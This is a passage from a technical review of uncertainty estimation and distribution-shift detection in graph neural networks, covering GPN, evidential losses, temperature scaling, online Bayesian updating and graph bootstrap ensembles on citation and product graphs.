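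No single GPN score detects both kinds of shift. A user could flag a paper when either score is low, but this produces more false alarms. If each threshold flags 5% of ordinary papers, the two together can flag up to 10%. For this reason, GEBM, described in the previous section, merges scores at several scales.

Feature evidence detects coin flips better on OGBN Arxiv than on CoraML. This may be because OGBN Arxiv represents each paper by averaged word embeddings rather than a list of its words, so a vector of zeros and ones is probably far from the features of any real paper.

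Stadler and colleagues also tested the distance-based model of Zhao and colleagues, which used separate settings for OOD detection and for finding misclassified nodes. They objected that this leaks knowledge of the test into training, and gave the distance-based counts a single weight of 0.001. With that weight, the model's evidence detected withheld classes on Amazon Photos with an AUROC of 69.1%, whereas Zhao's group had reported 93.4% with a weight of 0.1. The two studies also used different training splits, so the weight may not explain the whole gap.

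### Accuracy and calibration as corruption spreads

GPN's advantage in classifying corrupted nodes depends on how extreme the corruption is. With normally distributed features, it classified 81.5% of corrupted papers correctly on CoraML, 88.3% of corrupted products on Amazon Photos and 65.5% of corrupted papers on OGBN Arxiv. The best baselines reached 21.0%, 24.0% and 51.3%. With features set by coin flips, GPN led by only two to three points on the first two datasets and trailed an ensemble of GCNs by 1.5 points on OGBN Arxiv.

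Stadler and colleagues then corrupted a growing share of CoraML's papers with normally distributed noise. GPN's accuracy fell by less than 5% even with 80% of the papers corrupted, while the baselines' accuracy fell by more than 50% with only 20% corrupted.

A rough calculation shows why the two kinds of model differ so much. If a paper has five neighbours and 20% of papers are corrupted at random, the chance that at least one of the six is corrupted is $1-0.8^6$, or 74%. A GCN mixes the features of all six in its first layer, so the noise reaches most papers immediately. GPN gives corrupted papers almost no counts and needs only some clean papers nearby. Even when 80% of papers are corrupted, the chance that all six are corrupted is only 26%, and ten steps of spreading can bring in evidence from farther away.

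Stadler and colleagues also found that GPN stayed relatively calibrated as corruption spread, while the baselines did not. GPN's ECE was already 12.8% on clean CoraML validation papers.

The GPN paper mistakenly says that GPN's average epistemic uncertainty decreases, as desired, as more nodes are corrupted. The accompanying graph plots average epistemic confidence, which falls, so uncertainty rises. Only this reading fits Axiom 2 and GPN's formula. If corrupted nodes have no pseudo-counts and 80% of nodes are corrupted at random, average aggregated evidence drops to a fifth. The baselines became more confident even as their accuracy fell sharply.

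In the two corruption tests, aggregated evidence barely changes when one paper among clean ones is corrupted, but it falls steadily as corruption increases across the whole graph. An operator could therefore monitor its average to detect widespread feature corruption, although it is a poor guide to which papers are corrupted.

When Stadler and colleagues randomly perturbed a fraction of the edges, aleatoric uncertainty increased for every model, but GPN's average epistemic uncertainty stayed constant. They consider this reasonable because rewiring leaves the average evidence in a node's neighbourhood unchanged. A user who monitors only the total pseudo-count will therefore miss a shift that makes neighbours less informative about the class, even though the class probabilities change.

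On unmodified graphs, aleatoric scores were also mostly better than epistemic scores at finding misclassified nodes, for both GPN and the baselines. GPN performed about as well as the baselines on this task.

### A rerun with a very different accuracy

Damke and Hüllermeier later reran GPN under normally distributed noise and found much lower accuracy than Stadler and colleagues had reported. On CoraML, accuracy was 17.86% in the rerun and 81.53% in the original study. Guessing among the seven classes would give about 14%. The rerun's accuracy was also near the guessing level on other graphs, at 12.63% on Amazon Photos (eight classes) and 4.35% on OGBN Arxiv (40 classes). For coin-flip features on CoraML, however, the two studies nearly agree, at 80.36% and 80.98%.

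The studies differ in several ways that might matter.

| | Stadler and colleagues | Damke and Hüllermeier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy column | Accuracy on corrupted nodes | Labelled as in-distribution accuracy |
| Corruption | One node at a time | A random subset of test nodes |
| Noise | Replaces the features | Described as added to the features |
| Code | Original implementation | Built on the original, with the same splits and settings |

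The conflict remains despite the different label on the accuracy column. If the rerun measured accuracy on corrupted nodes, the two figures are comparable and disagree. If it measured accuracy on clean nodes, noise elsewhere in the graph must have ruined the predictions for those nodes. That would contradict Fuchsgruber and colleagues, who corrupted half of Coauthor Physics and found that GPN's predictions for the clean half remained good.

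Corrupting many nodes at once is not a convincing explanation either. In the original study, GPN lost less than 5% of its accuracy with 80% of nodes corrupted, although this comparison is direct only if the accuracy figure includes the corrupted nodes. Adding noise to the features instead of replacing them should make little difference, because both almost erase the original words. A CoraML paper contains about 50 of the 2,879 vocabulary words, so its word vector has a squared length of about 50, while the noise has an average squared length of 2,879.

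In the rerun, Damke and Hüllermeier tested GPN with two ways of weighting the edges, the symmetric matrix and the random-walk matrix. The two versions have the same accuracy to two decimal places on all six graphs under normally distributed noise, but differ slightly under coin flips, as one would expect. The predicted classes under normally distributed noise therefore seem not to depend on the edge weights. This would happen if every scored node received the same class, for example because all its class counts were zero and the program always broke the tie the same way. But the uncertainty scores from the same test do depend on the weights. On CoraML, total uncertainty has an AUROC of 96.59% with one matrix and 92.65% with the other.

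None of these comparisons explains the gap. The CUQ-GNN paper reports 17.86% again, but the whole row is identical to the earlier one, so it is not a second measurement. GPN's design makes the higher figure more plausible, since a node without pseudo-counts of its own takes its class from its neighbours. Until someone explains the lower figure, it is not safe evidence that LOP-GPN or CUQ-GNN classifies noisy nodes better than GPN.

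### Shifts in the structure of the graph

Few real systems receive random features, although they make a convenient test. The popularity, locality and density splits of Bazhenov and colleagues imitate a more common problem, in which people label one part of a graph and then apply the model to another. For each split, Bazhenov and colleagues rank the nodes by the chosen property and randomly divide the top half into training nodes (30% of all nodes), validation nodes (10%) and unshifted test nodes (10%). The next 10% in the ranking form a buffer, and the last 40% are the shifted test nodes. A larger buffer makes the shift more severe.

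The loss of accuracy varied widely between datasets. The locality split reduced accuracy by 30.9% on Amazon Photos but only 1.2% on Coauthor CS. The density split had little effect on most graphs but lowered accuracy by 17.1% on CoraML. The results also show that detecting a shift is a different task from detecting errors.

| Dataset | Fall in accuracy under the density split (%) | AUROC of softmax entropy (%) |
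|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 17.1 | 81.6 |
| CiteSeer | 8.4 | 66.9 |
| Amazon Computers | 7.9 | 44.2 |
| Coauthor CS | 4.9 | 50.9 |
| Amazon Photos | 3.6 | 41.1 |
| Coauthor Physics | 1.4 | 37.5 |
| PubMed | 0.8 | 58.6 |
| OGB-Products | 0.1 | 36.0 |

Entropy detected the shifted nodes best on the two graphs where accuracy fell most. On OGB-Products, entropy tended to be lower on shifted nodes than on familiar ones, but the classifier was almost as accurate on them, so there was little extra error to detect. The result on Amazon Computers is more worrying, because accuracy fell by 7.9% and entropy still tended to be slightly lower on the shifted nodes.

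Bazhenov and colleagues link the poor detection to the known inability of standard GNNs to count triangles, which define local density. This explains an AUROC near 50% but not one of 36%, which is worse than chance. The low-density half of a graph also contains many hubs, which have too many neighbours for most of them to be linked to one another. A GNN may be unusually confident at these hubs because it combines evidence from many neighbours.

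#### Simple scores against GPN

Bazhenov and colleagues compared six uncertainty methods on seven datasets. They left out OGB-Products because some methods could not process it. The average ranks for OOD detection are below, where 1 is best.

| Method | Popularity | Locality |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy of one GNN | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Ensemble of GNNs | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| GPN | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Several GPNs combined | 3.1 | 4.3 |
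| Natural Posterior Network with a GNN encoder | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Several of these combined | 5.7 | 5.4 |

GPN thus performed worse than the entropy of an ordinary classifier on both splits. Under the popularity split, this may be because GPN's averaging gives a paper with two ordinary neighbours about as much evidence as one with fifty. The class scores of an ordinary GCN tend to grow with the number of links, so its entropy partly reflects popularity.

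Results from a modified network fit this explanation. Bazhenov and colleagues replaced the GCN layers with GraphSAGE layers, added skip connections, and processed each node's features separately before the first round of message passing. Under the popularity split, accuracy on the shifted nodes improved for five of seven datasets and did not significantly worsen for any, but detection worsened for all seven. Under the locality split, accuracy on the shifted nodes improved for three datasets and worsened for two, while detection worsened for six.

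They interpret this as a trade-off, because a representation that works equally well on familiar and shifted nodes contains less information about which nodes are shifted. Both explanations may be right, since the modified layers could improve accuracy partly by making the representation depend less on the number of links.

Methods designed to withstand shift rarely beat ordinary training by much. Ensembles and Mixup gave the most consistent gains in accuracy on shifted nodes. Mixup trains the network on blends of different nodes' representations. Techniques meant to make representations indistinguishable between domains ranked close to ordinary training.

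Later experiments support parts of this picture. On CoraML's low-PageRank nodes, GEBM also did worse than a GCN's raw energy. Vieira and colleagues found that ensembles improved likelihood only slightly under the density split. This is consistent with the ensembles' good ranks here, because small disagreements between members can still rank nodes usefully.

### When shift breaks calibration

Bahi's study of July 2026 asks whether confidence remains trustworthy after a shift, without trying to detect which nodes have shifted. In the model graph from the background section, the true log-odds of a correct prediction are $\kappa$ times those that the classifier reports. The correction follows directly: divide every log-odds by

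$$T^*=\frac1\kappa .$$

This is temperature scaling, a standard method that usually chooses $T$ from labelled validation data. In the earlier example, homophily fell from 0.8 to 0.6 and $\kappa$ was 0.28, so $T^*$ is about 3.6. A prediction made with 90% confidence has log-odds of 2.20. Dividing by 3.6 gives 0.61, or 65% confidence, which matches the accuracy of such predictions.

For noisier features at constant homophily $h$, the formula is

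$$T^*=1+\frac{\gamma}{1+4\rho\,h(1-h)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the added noise variance relative to the original and $\rho$ is the original signal-to-noise ratio. With $h=0.8$ and $\rho=1$, doubling the noise variance ($\gamma=1$) gives a temperature of 1.61, and 90% confidence should become 80%.

With $K$ equally common classes, homophily $h$ scales the average class signal by $(hK-1)/(K-1)$. A fall in $h$ from 0.8 to 0.6 cuts this signal by two-thirds with two classes, but by only 30% with seven. The same rise in cross-class links therefore weakens the signal less when there are more classes.

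#### One temperature for the whole graph

A single temperature corrects every node if the shift affects them all equally, and Bahi proves that in that case varying the temperature between nodes can only make the likelihood worse. When half the nodes have noisy features and half are clean, a single temperature is a compromise between the two groups. Bahi tried adjusting the temperature for each node using signals such as agreement with neighbours and sensitivity to small changes. This improved the ranking of errors only slightly, and signals from the graph added nothing to what the class scores already contained.

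The formula uses the new homophily, which can't be computed without labels. Bahi's practical method, STAC, instead estimates accuracy on unlabelled target data and chooses the temperature that makes average confidence equal to that estimate. STAC makes two accuracy estimates and uses the lower one. The first comes from the share of predictions above a confidence threshold carried over from the source graph, and the second from how often predictions agree when the features and edges are slightly perturbed.

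On synthetic graphs with shifted features, STAC reduced the ECE from 20.3% to 10.0%. The table gives the ECE in percent on five real graphs after Bahi added noise to their features. The source temperature comes from labelled data from before the shift. The oracle temperature comes from the labels of the shifted nodes, which a deployed system would not have.

| Graph | Homophily | No correction | Source temperature | STAC | Oracle temperature |
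|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.05 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 2.2 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.38 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 43.2 | 2.4 |
| tolokers | 0.59 | 13.2 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 1.5 |
| minesweeper | 0.68 | 12.3 | 7.2 | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| questions | 0.84 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The oracle results support the theory, since a single oracle temperature nearly removes the calibration error even on graphs far from the model's assumptions. A single oracle temperature also worked after random rewiring, with an ECE of at most 3% on all five graphs. STAC itself did worse than no correction on every real graph. On amazon-ratings, it estimated an accuracy of 81% when the true figure was 38%, and raised average confidence to match its estimate. This 43-point overestimate accounts for the whole calibration error.

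Temperature scaling never changes a predicted class, and with two classes it also preserves the ranking of nodes by confidence. Perfect calibration after a shift can therefore leave accuracy and error detection unchanged.

### Accuracy on the GOOD benchmark

GOOD, published in 2022, is a benchmark for graph models under distribution shift. Its concept-shift settings change the relation between inputs and labels, and models are scored on their accuracy on the shifted nodes. In *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion*, Xu, Regol and colleagues (2026) report that their method was the most accurate of 14 on all seven settings they tested.

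Their method, from September 2026, makes each node's representation depend on one random number $\omega$, drawn from a standard normal distribution and shared by the whole graph:

$$H(\omega)=\sum_{n=0}^{P}H_n\,\Psi_n(\omega).$$

The $\Psi_n$ are Hermite polynomials, beginning with $\Psi_0=1$ and $\Psi_1=\omega$. The coefficient $H_0$ is the average representation, and the other coefficients describe how the representation varies. Each layer passes the coefficients through two kinds of filter, one that smooths values across links and one that emphasises differences between neighbours. "Doubly spectral" refers to the two expansions, one over patterns on the graph and the other over polynomials in $\omega$.

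The network evaluates the representation at a few fixed values of $\omega$ and takes a weighted average of the resulting class probabilities, so it needs no random sampling. Suppose a node's log-odds are $2+\omega$. Evaluating at $\omega=1$ and $\omega=-1$ gives log-odds of 3 and 1, or probabilities of 95.3% and 73.1%. Their average is 84.2%, slightly less confident than the 88.1% at the mean log-odds of 2.

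For shifted data, DSS-Hybrid multiplies this network's class scores by a learned weight and adds the result to the class scores of an ordinary two-layer GCN. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| GOOD setting | Ordinary training | Best other method | DSS-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBAS, by colour | 82.43 | 87.29 | 88.57 |
| WebKB, by university | 27.16 | 30.83 | 40.77 |
| Twitch, by language | 51.59 | 57.20 | 61.21 |
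| Cora, by word | 64.03 | 64.73 | 64.81 |
| Cora, by degree | 60.30 | 61.73 | 62.73 |
| arXiv, by time | 65.64 | 66.08 | 66.76 |
| arXiv, by degree | 54.81 | 64.34 | 66.43 |

The lead ranges from 0.08 points on Cora by word to 9.94 points on WebKB. Only part of this lead comes from representing uncertainty. In the version without a GCN, allowing the representation to vary with $\omega$ raised accuracy under shift by 1.7 points on Cora by word, 1.2 on Cora by degree and 0.6 on arXiv by time. The smoothing and difference filters work without random variation and probably account for much of the rest.

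These results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the method's probabilities stay calibrated on GOOD's shifted nodes. The study's calibration results come from 14 datasets without a shift, where the version without a GCN had a lower Brier score than two other uncertainty-aware methods on every dataset. One of those methods was only 9% accurate on Texas, a graph with five classes, so some of the comparisons were easy to win.

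Detection uses a separate score, the energy of the average class scores, which is spread along the edges as in GNNSafe and does not use the variation with $\omega$. Accordingly, the AUROC for altered links on Cora stayed between 90.8% and 91.2% as the highest polynomial order changed from 0 to 3. DSS-Hybrid had the highest AUROC in seven of 11 detection settings. On Twitch it reached 95.8%, compared with 51.7% for GPN, but its training included an energy penalty that GPN lacks. That penalty raises GNNSafe's AUROC on Twitch from 66.8% to 95.4%.

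A model can classify well but still fail at detection. On Twitch, the version without a GCN classified 68.4% of familiar users correctly, close to the hybrid's 70.5%, but its energy did not separate familiar users from those in other regions.

### Updating the classifier as the graph grows

All the methods above keep their weights fixed after training, but a model can also keep learning as new nodes arrive. Jinwen Xu, Mateos Buckstein and Lu developed an online Bayesian method for this in September 2026. It trains a GNN encoder once, freezes it, and then updates only the last layer, which turns a node's representation into class scores.

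Each weight in that layer has a normal distribution with a mean and a variance. When a batch of nodes arrives, the method first predicts their classes. It then receives their true labels and updates the weights. The precision of a weight, which is one over its variance, changes as follows:

$$T_{j,c}\leftarrow\lambda\,T_{j,c}+\eta\sum_v p_{v,c}(1-p_{v,c})\,z_{v,j}^2+\eta\,\frac{\beta}{\Sigma^*_{j,c}} .$$

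Here $z_{v,j}$ is entry $j$ of node $v$'s representation, $p_{v,c}$ is the node's predicted probability for class $c$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The factor $\lambda$, slightly below 1, gradually reduces the influence of old batches. The last term keeps each weight close to its value after training, more strongly if the weight's variance $\Sigma^*_{j,c}$ was small at that point.

Without forgetting, precision would grow with every batch until the weights could hardly move. If each batch adds one unit of precision and there is no last term, $\lambda=0.995$ makes precision level off at $1/(1-0.995)=200$, giving an effective memory of roughly the last 200 batches.

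The new labels change the means of the weights but do not appear in this formula, so a batch of surprising labels adds exactly as much precision as one that matches the predictions. The variance therefore does not by itself show that the data have shifted.

The strongest test uses OGBN Arxiv. The model trains on papers from before 2018 and then receives papers from 2019 and 2020 in 100 batches. Lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) is better.

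| Method on OGBN Arxiv | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 39.91 | 2.23 | 13 |
| Graph attention network | 29.67 | 2.43 | 7 |
| Ensemble | 40.23 | 2.25 | 15 |
| Bayesian last layer, fixed | 50.49 | 2.16 | 23 |
| Bayesian last layer, updated online | 54.31 | 1.64 | 9 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy over the ensemble came before any update. The updates added 3.8 points of accuracy and reduced the ECE from 23% to 9%, the clearest case here of one intervention improving both accuracy and calibration under a natural shift. The attention network had the lowest ECE but was the least accurate method in the table.

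The absolute accuracies suggest that the baselines were weak. In the GPN study, GCN-based methods classified 65% to 67% of OGBN Arxiv papers correctly even after coin-flip corruption. Those models were trained with access to the whole graph, whereas the encoder here was trained without the later papers. The online task is therefore harder, but the 14-point lead is only over these baselines, not over the best available classifier.

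On Cora the updated model reached 81.9%, compared with 64.7% for the best baseline outside the proposed family. Updating added only 0.4 points. The training papers were a random 5% sample and the rest arrived in random batches, so this experiment mainly tests learning from few labels.

The calibration figures for three small graphs of university web pages, Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, are harder to interpret. Each batch contains only about 7 to 11 nodes, and the ECE is an average over batches. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts with 80% confidence and each bin contains one node, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 when the prediction is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. The expected ECE is then $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=0.32$. The reported values for these graphs, from 21% to 47%, could therefore be largely due to small samples.

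The predictions in these tests use only the mean weights. The variances affect how far each weight moves in an update, but the scores do not measure whether those variances identify nodes about which the model knows little. The method also needs the true labels of each batch before the next one arrives. Authors or editors may supply them quickly in a citation archive, but in fraud review they may take months to emerge, and the model would have to keep using its old weights until then.

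## Does the count measure ignorance? Tests with growing graphs

A pseudo-count stands in for a number of examples, so it should grow when the model has more examples to learn from. With real counts, mutual information falls towards zero as examples are added. A Bayesian update from Dir(1,1) on ten coin tosses, half of them heads, leaves a mutual information of 0.040. After 1,000 tosses, half of them heads, it is 0.0005.

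Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, turned this behaviour into two requirements. Average epistemic uncertainty must never rise as the sample grows, and must fall at some point. With unlimited data, the predicted distribution over class probabilities must shrink to a single point, the true probabilities. Both requirements concern inputs like those in the training data, so the prediction for a paper from an unknown field may stay uncertain however many papers from known fields are in the training data.

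### Objections to evidential training

A network can learn class probabilities from labels because labels are random draws from those probabilities. To learn a distribution over class probabilities in the same way, it would need random draws of probability vectors. No dataset contains them, since each input has only one vector of true probabilities. Bengs and colleagues conclude that there is no correct distribution for an evidential loss to favour.

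Without its entropy term, the loss that PostNet and GPN use is lowest when the Dirichlet distribution collapses to a point, even after a single label. The entropy term prevents the collapse by pulling each prediction towards a flat prior. Ordinary Bayesian learning has one prior for the whole dataset, and its influence fades as data accumulate. Evidential training instead adds a copy of the prior with every example, so the balance between data and prior never changes. One could reduce the entropy weight $\lambda$ as the sample grows, but the schedule rather than the data would then determine the uncertainty.

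The argument is stronger than the original evidence for it. When Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin with $\lambda=1$, the entropy of the best distribution fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000. These values closely match a calculation with a single penalty for the whole dataset. With one penalty per toss, the entropy would have stayed near its maximum of about 10 bits. Two of their three proofs also contain an error, because they treat the differential entropy of a point mass as zero instead of minus infinity (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024, *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*). After correction, the theorem about small $\lambda$ fails. The theorem about large $\lambda$ becomes stronger, because any positive $\lambda$ leaves some uncertainty even with unlimited data.

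Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compare evidential models with a reference distribution. They draw many training sets from the same source, train an ordinary classifier on each, and record how much the predictions vary at each input. An evidential model's distribution should resemble this spread. In their test, the true probability of one class followed a sine curve, and they retrained the classifier on 100 fresh samples. The evidential models' intervals differed substantially from the reference, most of all where there were no training data, and changing $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5 did not help much. They describe $\lambda$ as setting an uncertainty budget for the training points. Their theorem about $\lambda$ is weak, since it shows only that some value of $\lambda$ gives the wrong spread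 at some input.

Shen and colleagues derived the exact distribution that minimises several evidential losses, including PostNet's, and found that it does not depend on sample size. When they trained such models on increasingly large image datasets, accuracy rose but average epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern for an evidential classifier on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs.

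### The optimum with unlimited data

In October 2026, Meneghini and colleagues extended this result to graphs. Take a node whose true class probabilities, given the whole graph and its features, are $p$. Let $Q$ be the predicted distribution. Averaged over the labels the node could have, GPN's loss is

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}\Big[-\sum_c p_c\ln\theta_c\Big]-\lambda H(Q).$$

The entropy $H(Q)$ is the average of $-\ln Q(\theta)$, so dividing the loss by $\lambda$ gives

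$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(\theta)}{\prod_c\theta_c^{\,p_c/\lambda}}\right].$$

Up to a constant, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $Q$ to the density proportional to $\prod_c\theta_c^{p_c/\lambda}$. The divergence is lowest when the two are equal, and the density is a Dirichlet distribution. The optimum is therefore

$$Q^*=\mathrm{Dir}\left(1+\frac{p}{\lambda}\right).$$

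The entries of $p$ sum to one, so the parameters sum to $\alpha_0=C+1/\lambda$ for $C$ classes. With seven classes and $\lambda=0.01$, the total is 107, of which 100 are pseudo-counts, whether the graph has 500 nodes or five million. The mutual information is roughly $(C-1)/(2\alpha_0)$, or 0.028 here.

The table gives the optimum for a node with two possible classes, whose true probabilities are 80% and 20%. The entropy of these probabilities is 0.500.

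| $\lambda$ | Optimal distribution | Probability of the first class | Aleatoric (expected entropy) | Epistemic (mutual information) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dir(1.8, 1.2) | 60.0% | 0.534 | 0.139 |
| 0.1 | Dir(9, 3) | 75.0% | 0.523 | 0.039 |
| 0.01 | Dir(81, 21) | 79.4% | 0.504 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | Dir(801, 201) | 79.9% | 0.501 | 0.0005 |

Someone who chooses $\lambda$ thus also chooses the epistemic uncertainty, and to a lesser extent the aleatoric uncertainty.

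A trained GPN can be far from this optimum. On PubMed, with $\lambda=0.001$ and three classes, the optimal epistemic uncertainty is about 0.001, but Meneghini and colleagues measured an average of 0.000005, or roughly 200,000 counts at a typical node. That is ten times the number of papers in the graph. The loss does little to prevent this, since going from 1,000 to 200,000 counts raises it by only 0.009 for a node with all its counts in the true class. The theorem therefore explains why evidence need not track the amount of data, but it does not predict how much evidence a real model assigns.

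### Mixtures, learned pooling and distance to labels

CUQ-GNN uses the same loss as GPN, so the same counts minimise it. Its graph network changes only how the model computes them.

In LOP-GPN, the parameters of each distribution in the mixture also sum to $C+1/\lambda$ with unlimited data, and disagreement between the distributions can only add to the remaining uncertainty. On PubMed, LOP-GPN's average epistemic uncertainty was 0.181, about 36,000 times GPN's. The two models share an encoder design, a density model and a value of $\lambda$, so most of this difference comes from the pooling rule rather than from the information available to each model.

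GKDE, the path-length kernel behind the prior in Zhao and colleagues' model, does accumulate evidence. If 5% of nodes have labels, a node with 62 neighbours has about three labelled ones, which contribute 0.75 counts at GKDE's usual bandwidth. A node with 1,245 neighbours has about 62 labelled ones, which contribute 15 counts. If the number of labels within some fixed distance grows without limit, the optimal distribution shrinks to a point.

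The Dirichlet distribution may shrink to the wrong point. Its limit depends on the classes of nearby labelled nodes, weighted by the kernel, not on the node's true class probabilities. If 62% of a paper's labelled neighbours share its class, GKDE's distribution can still concentrate near a probability of 62% for that class, even when the paper's words leave no doubt about its topic. If the graph stays sparse, so that each node has only a few nearby labels, the counts stop growing and some uncertainty remains. The full model also uses dropout, which can keep its predictions varying even after the Dirichlet distribution has shrunk.

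### What more data means on a graph

The first 1,000 of 10,000 independent examples are equivalent to a sample of 1,000, but the first 1,000 nodes of a larger graph need not resemble a 1,000-node graph from the same model. Suppose a model of random graphs gives every node about five links at any size. Each pair of nodes is then linked with probability 0.005 in a 1,000-node graph and 0.0005 in a 10,000-node graph, so the first 1,000 nodes of the larger graph have on average only half a link each among themselves. A change in uncertainty between the two sizes could therefore come from the change in structure.

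A family of graph models is projective if deleting nodes from a large graph gives exactly the distribution that the model assigns to the smaller graph. Random graphs with a fixed link probability are projective, but *Consistency under sampling of exponential random graph models* (2011) shows that many models defined by a joint distribution over all links are not. Meneghini and colleagues therefore restrict their test to projective models and require each larger training set to contain the smaller ones.

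This restriction excludes the sparse graphs that most resemble citation networks. *A note on the role of projectivity in likelihood-based inference* (2017) argues that statisticians may do better to study replication, in which they observe a growing number of separate graphs from the same source. Replication does not require a projective model and suits molecules, which come as many small graphs, but machine learning has only one citation record.

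### Growing graphs from 500 to 10,000 nodes

Meneghini and colleagues generated graphs from two projective models. In both, every node has a hidden position between 0 and 1, which affects its links, its class and its 12 noisy features. The seven classes are equally common. In the exponential-decay model, two nodes at distance $u$ are linked with probability $e^{-15u}$, which is 47% at a distance of 0.05 and 1% at 0.3. In the block model, the positions fall into seven blocks, with link probabilities of about 85% within a block and 2% between blocks.

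For each model they drew 20 graphs of 10,000 nodes, and made five smaller graphs from each by keeping only its first nodes, with 500 nodes in the smallest. They trained every method from scratch at each size, with labels for 5% of the nodes.

The average epistemic uncertainty of GPN, LOP-GPN and CUQ-GNN stayed roughly constant on the exponential-decay graphs, although the number of labels rose from 25 to 500. Epistemic uncertainty fell in the two GKDE-based models, but some remained at 10,000 nodes. On the largest graphs, changing $\lambda$ alone substantially changed the aleatoric uncertainty of the evidential models. The block model gave similar results.

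Some of the flat curves are weak evidence because the models fitted the data poorly. GPN's accuracy on the exponential-decay graphs averaged 55.5%, against 94.0% for the APPNP version of CUQ-GNN. One version of GPN with the distance penalty of Hart and colleagues reached 15.8%, where guessing gives 14.3%. The penalised versions also ran with $\lambda=0$, for which the theorem predicts unlimited evidence instead of a fixed amount. CUQ-GNN's result is the most convincing because it classified well and its uncertainty still did not fall. On the block model, GPN itself reached 78.6%, not far below the best evidential model.

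### Ensembles trained on resampled graphs

The members of an ordinary ensemble start training from different random states but use the same graph, so comparing them cannot show how much the predictions depend on which links happened to form. Meneghini and colleagues use graph bootstrap ensembles, which also vary the graph by training members on resampled versions of the observed one.

To resample the links, the method finds the 20 nodes most similar to each node. It estimates the chance of a link from $i$ to $j$ as the share of the nodes similar to $i$ that are linked to $j$, then averages the estimates for the two directions. If 12 of the 20 nodes similar to $i$ are linked to $j$, and 8 of the 20 nodes similar to $j$ are linked to $i$, the averaged probability is 50%. The method then draws each possible link independently with its averaged probability. Nodes, features and labels stay the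 same. Meneghini and colleagues drew 25 graphs this way and trained four networks on each, 100 in total.

The design splits epistemic uncertainty into a part from the data and a part from training. Let $\bar\theta_b$ be the average prediction of the networks trained on graph $b$, $\theta_{b,s}$ the prediction of one of them, and $\bar\theta$ the average over all networks. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar\theta)-\operatorname*{mean}_b H(\bar\theta_b)}_{\text{data}}\;+\;\underbrace{\operatorname*{mean}_b\Big[H(\bar\theta_b)-\operatorname*{mean}_s H(\theta_{b,s})\Big]}_{\text{training}} .$$

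Suppose two networks are trained on each of two graphs. The networks trained on the first graph give a paper probabilities of 90% and 70% for a class, and those trained on the second give it 50% and 30%. The averages are 80% and 40% per graph, and 60% overall. The data part of the disagreement is then 0.086 and the training part 0.027, so most of the disagreement comes from the links.

The table gives the fall in epistemic uncertainty from 500 to 10,000 nodes for three types of network.

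| Graph model | GCN | APPNP | Attention network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | 94% | 91% | 61% |
| Blocks | 94% | 92% | 34% |

On the block model, the attention network's uncertainty fell by 42% up to an intermediate graph size and then rose again, mainly because of the training part. Ordinary ensembles of ten networks showed no consistent fall on either graph model. The training part also fell in the bootstrap ensembles, so resampling did more than add a second source of variation. As the graphs grew, the bootstrap ensembles' aleatoric estimates approached similar values for all three network types, whereas those of the ordinary ensembles depended strongly on the network type.

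The comparison with ordinary ensembles is not entirely fair, since the ensembles had a tenth as many members. More seriously, the method measured similarity in these experiments by the nodes' hidden positions, which determine their class probabilities. No user of a real graph would know these positions. APPNP's accuracy on the exponential-decay graphs was 94.6% with resampling and 80.8% without it, and the use of hidden positions may account for some of that gap.

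On real graphs, the method instead compares the nodes' sets of neighbours, and it distorts their structure. The share of links between nodes of the same class fell from 78.9% to 59.5% in CoraML and from 73.6% to 44.7% in CiteSeer. A bootstrap ensemble of GCNs then classified 68.7% of CoraML's papers correctly, compared with 81.6% for an ordinary ensemble.

As uncertainty falls, the predictions must also approach the right ones. Meneghini and colleagues compared the ensemble's predictions with those of networks trained on new graphs drawn from the true model, using a distance between probability vectors that has a maximum of 1. On the exponential-decay graphs, the distance stayed near 0.21 for GCNs and 0.29 for APPNP at every size, and rose from 0.45 to 0.62 for attention networks. They interpreted the GCN and APPNP values as good agreement, but the distance would have approached zero if both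 sets of predictions had converged to the same probabilities. Either the predictions from new graphs kept varying or the ensemble converged to different predictions. In both cases, the ensemble's small disagreement would understate the uncertainty.

There is no proof that graph bootstrap ensembles meet the two requirements, and Meneghini and colleagues call them only candidates. Resampling the links alone leaves out the uncertainty from observing only one set of labels, which could be large when 25 labels cover seven classes. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that current methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty capture only part of the variation between trained models and miss systematic error, so they tend to understate epistemic uncertainty.

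### Detecting unfamiliar nodes is a different task

Nearly all the evidence for evidential methods on graphs comes from OOD detection. *probly* gives the usual justification, which is that a model is most clearly ignorant about inputs from a distribution it has never seen. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) accordingly treats strong OOD detection as a sign of good epistemic uncertainty.

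If that were right, epistemic scores should detect OOD nodes better than aleatoric scores. Meneghini and colleagues tested this on PubMed. The table gives AUROCs in percent for six of their nine models, with the aleatoric score before the slash and the epistemic score, mutual information, after it.

| Model | Withheld classes | Coin-flip features | Normally distributed features |
|---|---|---|---|
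| CUQ-GNN with APPNP | 69.3 / 64.3 | 65.2 / 61.6 | 94.2 / 99.4 |
| CUQ-GNN with a GCN | 71.7 / 59.1 | 61.3 / 55.4 | 85.8 / 94.5 |
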